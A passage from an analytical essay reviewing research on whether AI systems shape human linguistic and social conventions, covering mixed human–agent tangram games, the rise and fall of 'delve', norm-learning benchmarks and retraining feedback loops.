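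A better test would use the deployed agents. Anagnou and Salge suggest reconstructing a real system from its logs, replaying it without communication between the agents, and checking whether the shared behaviour disappears. If it does, the agents had been maintaining it among themselves. If it persists, the source is more likely to be their training or instructions, where a developer could look for it.

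## Do people take up conventions from AI systems?

A convention that forms among AI agents matters to people mainly if they take it up too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents into the same groups to see whose wording the groups would adopt. Other researchers have looked for AI wording in talks, podcasts, news articles and research papers. Those records come from ordinary life, but in many of them it is hard to tell whether people have changed how they use language or an AI tool produced the wording for them.

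### People and agents describing the same shape

Each group had 24 players. Some were people, and the rest were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model from Alibaba that can interpret images. They all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, for 40 rounds:

1. Chance paired the players.
2. Each player described the figure in one English sentence, without seeing the partner's.
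3. Both then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. People earned more for higher scores.

The players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group, if any. The researchers measured agreement at the end by averaging the similarity score over every possible pair of players. If everyone had written the same sentence, the average would have been 1.

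| Agents | People | Agreement | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | 39% |

Compared with the group that had no agents, agreement was 8 percent higher with three agents, 23 percent lower with eight and 14.5 percent lower with twelve. It recovered with 18 agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree on a human description, a moderate number hinder agreement, and a large number lead the group to agree on the agents' wording.

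Part of this pattern could come from how agreement was measured. If people and agents had kept to two separate ways of describing the figure, average agreement would have been low wherever mixed pairs were common. With 18 agents, 55 percent of the pairs consist of two agents and 5 percent of two people. Copies of one model describe a figure in much the same way from the start, so the high score in that group doesn't show that people took up the agents' way of describing it.

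The descriptions are better evidence. At the end, common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. Another language model rated each description from 0, for pure geometry, to 1, for a vivid comparison with something real. The average over the last five rounds was 0.80 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. If all six people in the second group had kept comparing the figure to an animal, the average would have been about 0.2, so most of them must have switched to geometry. The rating for action was 0.39 in the first group and zero in the second, so they had also stopped describing the figure as doing anything.

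In a questionnaire after the game, people in the group with the most agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with the fewest. They still had a reason to use it, because matching paid, as it does in Young's model. Their switch to geometric descriptions therefore doesn't show that any of them would describe a shape that way once the payments stopped.

Chen and colleagues recruited 127 people from Chinese universities and ran one group in each of eight conditions. Early luck can decide which convention a group reaches and how quickly, so another group with three agents might well have scored below the all-human one. The significance tests can't settle this, because the players being compared had influenced each other for 40 rounds. The drop with eight agents is large enough to take more seriously. Every group also described the same figure, which looks like a rabbit,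 and a less recognizable shape might have given different results.

### Agents that adopt and agents that persist

Three further groups each had eight agents and 16 people. In one, the researchers told the agents to reuse their partners' phrasing, which is close to following. In another, they told the agents to keep their own wording and avoid a partner's unless it fitted how they already saw the figure. This resembles stabilizing, except that no convention existed yet, so each agent was only preserving its own description.

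To measure influence, the researchers checked whether agents or people had used each word that lasted to the end of the game more, per head, when it first appeared. They did the same for ideas, meaning clusters of similar descriptions. They then divided the agents' score for ideas by the agents' score for words. A ratio below 1 means that the agents contributed more to the vocabulary than to the way the group saw the figure.

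| Eight agents, told to | Agreement | Influence on ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Play the game (no further instruction) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Adopt partners' wording | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Persist with their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |

Agents that adopted others' wording therefore had less influence over what the group ended up describing, with no detectable loss of agreement. Agents that persisted had more influence, and the group agreed less. This is encouraging for a developer who wants an assistant to leave people's conventions alone, but the ratio can fall either because agents lost influence over ideas or because they gained it over words. Even with adopting agents, agreement stayed well below the 0.70 of the all-human group, possibly because an agent that copies each new partner has nothing stable to copy while the people still disagree.

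The persistent agents made up a third of their group, more than the quarter that overturned a convention in Centola's experiment, but the group didn't adopt their wording. A minority can overturn a convention by persisting only if its members persist in the same thing. Centola's confederates all typed the same name, whereas each of these agents kept to its own sentence. The sentences were similar, but a partner who matched one exactly would not have matched the others.

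In the last of the three groups, the researchers replaced the model with a smaller one from the same family. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73, and the influence ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.46. They attribute this to the smaller model's inconsistency, since people cannot converge on an agent's description of the figure if it changes each time. Changing the model mattered about as much as changing the number of agents. A share of agents such as 33 percent is therefore not always a problem for mixed groups. Today's models are more capable than either of these and may behave differently from both.

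*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that people and AI agents coordinate less well with each other than with their own kind. In each pair, one partner described one of ten tangrams and the other tried to pick it out, and they swapped roles over 50 turns. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 percent correct while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to six. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56 to 99 percent but kept using nearly 60 words per description. Mixed pairs began at 54 percent and reached only about 70. In these pairs, people often proposed a short name for a figure, and the model didn't adopt it.

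In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep its messages short and to compare the figures to real things. Its messages became as brief as people's, and the mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate. But these pairs still did clearly worse than two people and reused less of each other's wording. Two GPT-5 agents with the same instructions did very well. The researchers suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. An assistant may therefore fail to follow its users' conventions even when its developer wants it to and it imitates their style. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may be better at this.

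### When people know or suspect that a partner is an AI

People might give less weight to what an AI system does because it is an AI system. As in the earlier calculations, this would weaken its effect on their conventions.

Chen and colleagues showed each person nine exchanges from the game that person had played. For each exchange, they asked whether the partner had been an AI and how willing the person would be to adopt the partner's description. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness was 0.46 points lower when people thought the partner was an AI. It was higher when the description was close to the group's average, so people might be less reluctant to adopt a supposed AI's description if it was already common. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI, but that result comes from only six people.

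The problem with this evidence is that people were guessing whether an AI wrote the descriptions. Someone who disliked a stiff geometric description may have concluded from the stiffness that it came from an AI. The wording would then have caused the reluctance, and hiding the source would not remove it. Earlier experiments point the other way. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, people align their vocabulary with a machine partner, and do so more when they believe the partner is a computer. They may have done so because they doubted a computer would understand any other word, which is less of a worry with a fluent chatbot.

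Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, avoided the guessing by randomly assigning whether groups were told that a computer-controlled player was a human or an AI. They put 236 people into groups of three and added one such player to each group. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player who put in 100 tokens therefore got back only 37.5 of them, but the group as a whole gained.

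The label made no detectable difference. Under both labels, contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to between 30 and 40. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, and a further test ruled out a gap of more than five, though the true margin is probably somewhat wider because the analysis treats three people who reacted to the same totals as independent. People responded to the group's contributions in the previous round and to their own. The label also had no detectable effect in a one-off game afterwards, in which each person chose whether to cooperate with a single partner from the group.

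This is limited evidence that people are indifferent to AI, because players saw only the group's total and couldn't tell what the fourth player had done. The fourth player gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, but this made no significant difference to what people contributed. The player's label therefore had little chance to matter. Mutzner and colleagues make the same point and limit their conclusion to settings with anonymous totals. Contributing to a pot is also a social norm rather than a convention, since each player does better by holding back. The tangram game is a closer comparison for how people open letters, because the recipient can see exactly how a letter opens.

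The difference between norms and conventions also explains an apparent conflict over how many agents are best. Agreement in the tangram game was lowest at an intermediate share of agents. But *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026), a mathematical model published in *PNAS*, found that cooperation peaks at an intermediate share. In the model, simulated people on a network play a prisoner's dilemma and copy successful neighbours. The agents never change their behaviour. Some reward cooperators and punish cheats, while others do nothing.

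For the case where everyone has k neighbours, and cooperating costs c and gives the other person a benefit b, Fu and colleagues derived the smallest share of rewarding agents that makes cooperation more common than cheating in the long run:

((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)

In their main example, k is 4 and c/b is 2/7, so the required share of agents is about 5 percent. Agents that do nothing need a share of about 17 percent, because they help only by separating cooperators from people who would exploit them. Cooperation is highest when agents make up 40 to 50 percent of the network. Above that share, agents break up the clusters in which cooperators support each other and block the connections through which cheats might learn to cooperate.

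Separating people can protect cooperation, but it doesn't help them settle on the same convention. An agent that describes a shape in its own way adds mismatches. The share of agents that works best in a dilemma is therefore a poor guide to the share that works best for conventions. The model's simulated people also may not learn as real people do.

### Did ChatGPT change how people speak?

Outside the laboratory, the evidence mostly concerns words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. Writing is less reliable evidence of changes in people than speech, which is harder to delegate to a model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model, so a rise in these words may only show that authors were using one.

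Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, told Scientific American (*ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*) that he became curious after noticing that he was saying "delve" more often. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) first identified the words that GPT models favour. They had several of these models edit older human texts with requests such as "Please polish this text", and compared the share of documents that contained each word before and after. The odds of a document containing "delve" were more than 50 times as high after editing.

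They then transcribed 360,445 academic talks from YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. A simple comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would mislead if "delve" had been on the rise anyway. So for each favoured word, the researchers built what economists call a synthetic control:

1. They picked about 100 comparison words that the models neither favour nor avoid, with meanings as close as possible to the favoured word.
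2. They looked for the weighted mixture of these words whose use had most closely tracked the favoured word over the four years before the release.
3. They treated the mixture's later course as an estimate of what the favoured word would have done without ChatGPT.
4. They repeated the procedure with each comparison word in the place of the favoured one, to see how often a gap as large would appear by chance.

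Use of "delve" rose above its control after the release, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was smaller when the researchers repeated the analysis with other dates in place of the release date. Many of the 20 most favoured words, including "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous", grew by about 25 to 50 percent a year, which would make a word roughly 40 to 85 percent more common over the 18 months of data. Others showed no clear change, and none fell significantly.

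The talks don't establish whether people's own speech had changed, because a speaker may be reading from a script that ChatGPT helped to write. Yakura and colleagues therefore kept only podcast episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. "Delve" rose significantly in podcasts on science and technology, business and education, but not in those on religion or sport. One would expect this pattern if the rise came from contact with AI-written text. Some doubt remains because hosts prepare introductions and questions, the guests change from year to year, and by 2024 "delve" was well enough known as a sign of ChatGPT that people on technology podcasts may have been joking about it.

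Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, designed a smaller study to distinguish changes in how people speak from their use of AI tools. They took 17 podcasts, listened to a sample from each to check that the talk was unscripted, and collected equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in total. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six became less common. The weighted average increase for the 20 words was about 23 percent, compared with a negligible 3 percent for their synonyms.

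The changes varied between individual words. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "realm" fell by 18 percent and "crucial" by 25 percent, although ChatGPT favours both. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but only from around 30 uses to around 50, which could be chance. "Align" rose by 37 percent, and some of that may come from technology podcasts discussing AI alignment. Lex Fridman's show also went from about a fifth of the words before 2022 to nearly a third afterwards, because its episodes got longer, so part of the average may reflect its guests.

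Together, the two studies make it likely that some people have started using some of ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech. The effect is modest and clearest in fields close to the technology. Neither study shows whether speakers learned the words from a chatbot or from colleagues who had. In either case the words would have moved from AI systems to people, and they would have spread further if people were also learning them from each other. Yakura and colleagues add that "delve" might come to make speakers seem less competent, which would give people a reason to stop using it.

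### News writing in 34 languages

Nearly all of this research concerns English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) extends it to news writing in other languages. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021, had it finish them, and compared its endings with the real ones. Juzek then listed the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most in that language.

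The lists are similar across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the words on each language's list became more common in the news in 26 languages. The average change across all 34 was a rise of 15 percent. Comparison words that the model used about as often as journalists did fell by 4.5 percent. The listed words rose by 26 percent in English and 71 percent in German, but fell by 30 percent in Japanese and 33 percent in Persian.

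These figures can't show whether journalists changed their own vocabulary, because a newsroom that drafts or translates articles with a chatbot would produce the same rise. The corpus consists of shuffled sentences without their sources, so Juzek could not check that the same outlets appear in both periods, and a different mix of outlets may explain some of the large swings in both directions. GPT-4.1-mini is also newer than the articles. If a word became fashionable in 2023 for unrelated reasons, the model could have learned it from the news, rather than journalists learning it from the model. This is less likely in English, where an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, overused much the same words.

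The study does give a reason to expect similar pressure on many languages at once. If chatbots influence how people write, they would nudge German, Turkish and Chinese writers towards the same few ideas. Separate communities would then no longer drift apart by accident, as they do in Young's model. But the effect depends on people using similar models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku shared many of GPT's word preferences in English, while Google's Gemini shared considerably fewer.

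### The rise and fall of "delve"

People who had really adopted a word would presumably keep using it after their tools stopped supplying it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) has data that bear on this, from an analysis of the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers. Researchers submitted papers for the 2024 conference in September 2023, so those were the first that many of them could have written with ChatGPT's help.

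| Uses per 10,000 words | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" rose and fell much as "delve" did, but "emphasize", "nuance" and "enhance" stayed high, like "underscore". Of 17 words that earlier researchers had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, and seven of those had fallen below their original level by 2026. Papers quoting chatbots don't explain the 2024 spike, because "delve" was almost as common in papers that never mentioned language models.

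The use of "delve" may have fallen because authors learned that it gives away the use of AI and started deleting it, or because newer models write it less often. Kosch and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that authors who were hiding their use of AI would have cut the other suspicious words too. Their argument isn't conclusive, since "delve" became far more notorious than the rest, but "underscore" was on the same published lists and its use kept rising. There is also direct evidence that the models changed. When Yakura and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 edit scientific abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" were over 300 times as high as in the human originals. The odds were about 100 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo and about 40 times as high for GPT-4o.

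On either explanation, "delve" never became a lasting habit among these authors. If it had, they would have kept writing it, and its rate would have settled above the 2022 level. Most of the 2024 spike probably came from the tool's word choices. The continued rise of "underscore" is harder to interpret, because current models may still use it often or authors may have picked it up, and published papers would look the same in both cases.

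CHI papers also show how easily a longer trend can be mistaken for the influence of AI. Their average word length hardly changed for almost four decades, then began to rise in 2021 or 2022, in papers submitted before ChatGPT existed. It rose faster afterwards. Kosch and colleagues describe AI as accelerating a change that was already under way, which matches Juzek's finding that many of the overused words were slowly becoming more common before 2022. But the conference also grew rapidly over these years, and in 2021 it replaced its page limit with a word limit, so the researchers can't say how much of the acceleration is due to AI. The papers didn't all come to sound alike, either. Their vocabulary became more varied, and although the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper rose by about a tenth from 2021, it returned to its old level in 2026.

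Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for speech. Yakura's recordings end in May 2024 and Anderson's in 2025, but the decline in usage in CHI papers is fully visible only in 2026. If people still say "delve" more than they used to after several years of models that avoid it, that would be good evidence that their own habits changed. If the word becomes less common in speech too, its spread will have depended on models continuing to use it.

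The theory of conventions gives a reason to expect a word like "delve" to fade once people stop getting it from AI systems. A listener understands "explore" just as well, so a speaker loses almost nothing by using a different word from everyone else. But when recipients expect a certain greeting, or colleagues need to share a name for something, anyone who goes back to the old form alone is worse off for not matching the others. A change of this kind that an AI system started could outlast the system, much as one of De Marzo's groups kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents had gone. An experimenter could test this with people in the tangram game. Chen and colleagues kept the agents in until the last round, but a new version could remove them halfway and check whether the remaining people still described triangles or went back to describing a rabbit.

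## The case for following a convention as it shifts

If people pick up wording from AI systems, a developer who doesn't want to influence them might prefer a system that uses whatever convention they use now. The argument for that policy has four premises:

1. With a convention, the right thing to do depends on what other people now do.
2. The people who live with a convention should settle which one they keep, and the machine should not.
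3. An AI system can tell what those people now do.
4. An AI system that follows them leaves their choice as it was.

If all four premises are true, following a convention as it shifts gives people the benefit of matching each other without reducing their say over the convention. The premises about conventions are fairly strong. Those about AI systems are weaker, and the last is false as stated, although the error may be small.

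### Why other people's conduct should count

In 2024, Leibo and colleagues used the telephone to illustrate how following a convention depends on other people following it. Someone who picks up has to say something to show that they are listening, and "hello" works only because other people say it. If everyone else switched to another word, the last person saying "hello" would have a reason to switch too. Leibo and colleagues don't count a practice as a convention if people copy it because it works better than the alternatives. The first premise is therefore true almost by definition, and the hard part is deciding which practices it covers. It covers opening a letter with "Dear", but not washing one's hands before surgery, which would still prevent infections even if other surgeons stopped doing it.

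*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an actor is sensitive to convention. The test starts with the actor's memories of what people did in some situation and replaces the action with a different one in a fraction f of them. The actor is sensitive to convention if the new action becomes more probable as f rises. An assistant would pass if it wrote "Hi" more often when more of its remembered letters opened that way, and fail if it always wrote "Dear". The test doesn't set how steeply the probability should rise, so an assistant that copies proportions would pass, as would one that strongly favours the majority.

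This theory describes what people treat as appropriate, which is not always good. The 2024 paper accepts that shared standards can also stabilize bad behaviour. It applies the theory to AI because only humans judge whether an AI system has behaved appropriately. That reason seems sufficient for following conventions about greetings, where little is at stake beyond how the recipient takes them, but not for following a convention that puts one group at a disadvantage.

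The case for letting people settle their own conventions is political. Leibo and colleagues argue that people who go on disagreeing can live together because they have ways of handling conflict, not because they share some deep objective that an AI system could discover and serve. A developer who chose one standard for everyone would probably impose some people's values on the rest. Leibo and colleagues would have the developer of a base model set basic safety and legal limits, and let communities and app makers adapt copies of it to their own standards. A comedy-writing assistant for a religious country would then differ from one for a secular country.

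This arrangement works best if people who dislike a community's standards can move to another one. Leibo and colleagues concede that moving may be too hard for someone with close ties to a network. Communities also affect outsiders. The recipient of a letter didn't choose the sender's assistant, so it isn't obvious that the sender's preferences should decide how the letter opens. The 2024 paper argues that the group's norms apply as soon as one person's assistant deals with someone else. It even suggests that a companion chatbot should represent the norms of wider society, and object mildly when its user's language might hurt others. The theory therefore supports following a community, which can mean going against an individual user.

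### Can an AI system tell what people now do?

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms by observing what others approve and disapprove of. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI newcomers can do this. Its motivating example is a robot in a care home where nobody has written down when someone may change the television channel or how residents line up for snacks.

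The experiment took place in simulated spaces such as a café or a clothing store. The newcomer had errands to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and shared the space with five to nine scripted agents. A hidden rule applied to everyone. It might forbid one of the doors or require a zigzag queue, and the researchers made all 50 rules arbitrary so that a model couldn't guess them from what it already knew. Nothing stopped an agent from breaking the rule, but a red X marked any agent that did. Each trial had two stages:

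1. For 200 steps, the newcomer saw everyone's moves and every red X, and kept revising a written guess about the rule.
2. The researchers froze the guess and gave the newcomer fresh errands, some in the same space and some in an unfamiliar one.

The table shows the results in the familiar space.

| | Errands completed | All errands completed without breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
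| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 99.7% | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could follow a rule it knew, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The human figure of 88 percent takes the best performance for each of 25 rules, so it shows that the rules were learnable, not how well a typical person would do.

The stronger models' guesses improved mainly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the rule and receiving corrections. A guess improved most after the model's own violation, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that contradicted this guess and drew no red X, but revised the guess only when it received a red X itself.

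This is a poor way to learn conventions. People have little reason to punish someone who departs from a convention, as Bicchieri's example of the lone bower shows. An assistant that writes "Dear", for example, is seldom told that the recipient found it stiff. Most of the evidence about a convention comes from other people following it without comment, and these models used that evidence least.

Yet De Marzo's agents readily followed majorities when they saw a list of what everyone else had chosen. Models can evidently respond to other people's choices once someone has picked out the choice that matters and counted the results, but they have more trouble spotting the relevant pattern in a stream of behaviour. A developer could avoid this problem for greetings by counting how recent letters open and giving the assistant the figures.

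NormGym doesn't test how well models keep up with a shifting convention, because its rules never changed. But a model that stops improving its guess after 50 steps doesn't look well prepared to keep up with one. Training helped only a little. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type, its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7 percent, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behavior. Larger or newer models may respond better to such training.

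### Measuring the norm first

Researchers can also work out what people are doing and tell the AI system. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* for a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross the same intersection. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent changing speed. The first to cross gets another 50. A collision wipes out both scores, then takes 100 points from the car and 150 from the pedestrian.

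The researchers recorded 3,456 crossings between pairs of people and compared the successful ones with the rest. In the successful crossings, one player claimed priority early and the other yielded. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0 degrees for pure selfishness to 90 for pure altruism, and in successful crossings the two angles soon added up to about 90. The players also recognised who had the advantage, so the one with the better position or speed usually went first.

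Yang and colleagues added these principles to the instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow for a game that lasts about six seconds, so they trained a small, fast program to imitate its decisions and had people play with the program. These pairs scored nearly four times as much as pairs in which the program imitated a model given only a description of the game, and 43 percent more than pairs of people.

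Caution explains a good part of the lead over human pairs. The norm-informed version scored only 12 percent more than a version that simply put avoiding collisions first. By those figures, the cautious version also beat human pairs, by about 28 percent.

The study is better evidence that following a convention differs from copying behaviour. Yang and colleagues also trained programs to imitate the recorded crossings, and none did as well as the norm-informed one when the programs played each other. The program trained on only the best crossings did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. No people played in these games, so they don't show which program people would have coordinated with best.

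The norm-informed program drew its principles from the crossings that scored highly on the researchers' criteria, not from what people do on average. Hardly anyone would object to rewarding speed and the absence of collisions in a crossing, but for a letter, someone would have to decide whether a good greeting is one that gets a quick reply, pleases the recipient or sounds professional. That decision would influence which convention the assistant followed.

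### Old habits and fast followers

A measured norm goes out of date if people change and nobody repeats the measurement, and training data have the same problem. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. In their theory, implicit norms change through repetition, and more slowly than explicit ones. In a language model, explicit norms correspond to instructions in the conversation and implicit ones to habits stored in the network's weights. Leibo and colleagues point out that a model trained only on text from 1950 would have absorbed very different assumptions about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025.

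A developer can override a model's old habit with an instruction if someone can put the new convention into words. "Open with 'Hi' unless the recipient uses 'Dear'" is easy to write, but it would be much harder to specify how warm a condolence letter should now be, so the model's habits will largely determine how warm its letters are.

The 2024 paper's solution is for AI systems to keep learning from the communities they serve, picking up approval and disapproval from what users say to them and from how users correct one another. NormGym suggests that models would learn more from the corrections they receive than from those they observe. A community would therefore have to put up with an assistant's mistakes before the assistant learned the community's conventions.

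Continual learning also makes a system easier to manipulate. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to speak offensively. A committed minority could also flood a system that adapts quickly with examples of its own convention and get the system to spread it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a new norm at once but start acting on it only after testing. This delay protects the system from a short campaign, but it also makes the system slower to adopt a change that most people have already made. The right speed depends on how easily a small group can dominate what the system sees and how much harm the old convention does in the meantime.

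### Does following leave people's choices alone?

Suppose an assistant's developer retrains it regularly on recent text, and some of that text comes from the assistant. The following loop is an illustration, not a published result. In each round:

1. The developer retrains the assistant on text of which a fraction q is AI-written. The rest reflects what people write themselves.
2. Retraining adds a small bias b towards one convention, here "Hi".
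3. Meanwhile, people see what the current assistant writes and close a fraction k of the gap between their usage and its usage.

Let g be the gap, meaning the assistant's share of "Hi" minus people's share. Retraining leaves a fraction q of the old gap and adds b, while people's movement takes away a fraction k of it. The new gap is therefore qg + b − kg. The gap stops changing when this equals g, which gives

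g = b/(1 − q + k)

Even after the gap settles, people's usage moves by kb/(1 − q + k) in every round, because they keep closing a fraction k of the gap and retraining keeps reopening it.

Suppose that q = 0.5, k = 0.1 and b = 0.02, and that people and the assistant initially open 50 percent of their letters with "Hi". The first retraining takes the assistant to 52 percent. In the next round, people move to 50.2 percent and the assistant to 53. The gap soon settles at about 3.3 percentage points, after which people's usage rises by a third of a point per round. The assistant always stays close to what people do, yet after 30 rounds it has moved their usage by about ten points. The table shows the movement per round for other values, with the bias still at two points.

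| AI-written share of training text | People close 10% of the gap | People close 30% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 points | 0.46 points |
| 50% | 0.33 points | 0.75 points |
| 90% | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |

Removing AI-written text from the training data would slow the drift but not stop it, as the top row shows. This is because models shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as "human" data, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out. The bias could have several sources. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research on why models write text that is less varied than what they learned from, and reports that researchers most consistently blame the later stages of training, which include training on human ratings. If raters slightly prefer one greeting, their ratings could push each new release a little towards it.

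Even an unbiased assistant that follows a convention slows a change that people are making for their own reasons. Suppose people would move towards "Hi" by two points a round if left alone. An assistant trained on the previous round's text settles 3.3 points behind them. Each round, its influence moves them back by a tenth of that gap, so they advance by about 1.7 points instead of two, which is a sixth slower.

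However, a system that never changes influences people much more. Suppose an assistant starts 20 points behind people, who are no longer changing on their own. If its developer never retrains it, people keep closing a tenth of the remaining gap until they have moved the whole 20 points. If the developer retrains it without bias, people and the assistant meet after people have moved only about 3.3 points. Following isn't neutral, but in this loop it is much closer to neutral than leaving the model alone.

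*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Each writer has a preferred style that never changes, and settles on a mixture of that style and the AI system's. A fixed system pulls everyone towards its original style. If the developer retrains the system on what the writers produce, and all of them give its style the same weight, the system ends up at the average of their preferred styles. The writers become equally similar to each other in both cases, but with retraining they gather around their own average instead of the system's original style. The paper also finds that personalized systems can preserve differences between writers, which favours letting communities adapt their own copies.

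Fixed preferences also limit how far usage drifts. Suppose we add the two-point bias to their model and carry over half of each version of the system into the next. If authors give the system a tenth of the weight, their usage moves by less than half a point in total. If they give it nine tenths, their usage moves by 36 points before it stops.

Fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption for matters of taste, such as sentence length. The assumption suits conventions less well, because people mostly want to match each other and have no reason to go back once everyone has changed. But the need to match also makes people slow to change. A lawyer whose correspondents expect "Dear" won't drift towards "Hi" just because an assistant has. So the drift should be greatest where a mismatch matters little, as with the words that people seem to have picked up from ChatGPT.

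Following also can't be neutral when people haven't yet settled on a convention. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a model that has to interpret an unclear term picks one meaning. Documents and tools repeat that meaning, and it can become a convention that is hard to reopen. An assistant that later followed common usage would be following an earlier model's choice. A model could avoid starting this process by asking the user or by offering more than one reading.

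### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The same kind of loop might also make people too sure of what they believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back and learn them again, until the population becomes confident in a false belief.

In their mathematical model, a number of people each try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. An AI adviser combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result to all of them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains what that person told the adviser earlier. Let N be the number of participants including the adviser, λ₁ the weight it gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives its report. A round trip from the people to the adviser and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

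(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, recycled evidence accumulates faster than new measurements, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, it exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1. A system with a billion users doesn't automatically exceed 1, though, because people tend to give each individual's opinion less weight in a larger group.

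A convention has no correct value independent of what people expect, but people can still double-count evidence about those expectations. If an assistant opens letters with "Dear" because past letters did, and it wrote many of those letters, recipients will overestimate how many people expect "Dear". Unlike a wrong measurement, this overestimate can become accurate, because people who believe that others expect "Dear" will write it.

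Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents whose opinions came from an online debating forum. In each round the agents consulted an authority whose views, unknown to them, came from their own. The group converged near one extreme on all four topics. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence about the topics. People can check facts, and models can learn from sources other than their users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both influences but leave open how strong they are.

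Their real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, messages to GPT-4 became less varied over the year, while messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo became more varied. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downwards on the main measure, although other measures gave mixed results for one update. Among the most active users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

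These findings don't establish lock-in. A message shows what someone wanted to discuss with a chatbot, not what they believe, and people may bring different tasks after an update because the model has become better at some of them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell, and call for randomized experiments. The data do suggest that updates can affect what many people write at about the same time. A developer that aims to follow people should therefore measure what they write without the assistant, because its users' messages may not be an independent record of their habits.

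### When custom and law disagree

Following convention is harder to justify in driving, because what most drivers do is sometimes illegal. Many drivers roll through a stop sign when nobody is near. Most US states require a full stop, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, although no federal rule requires one.

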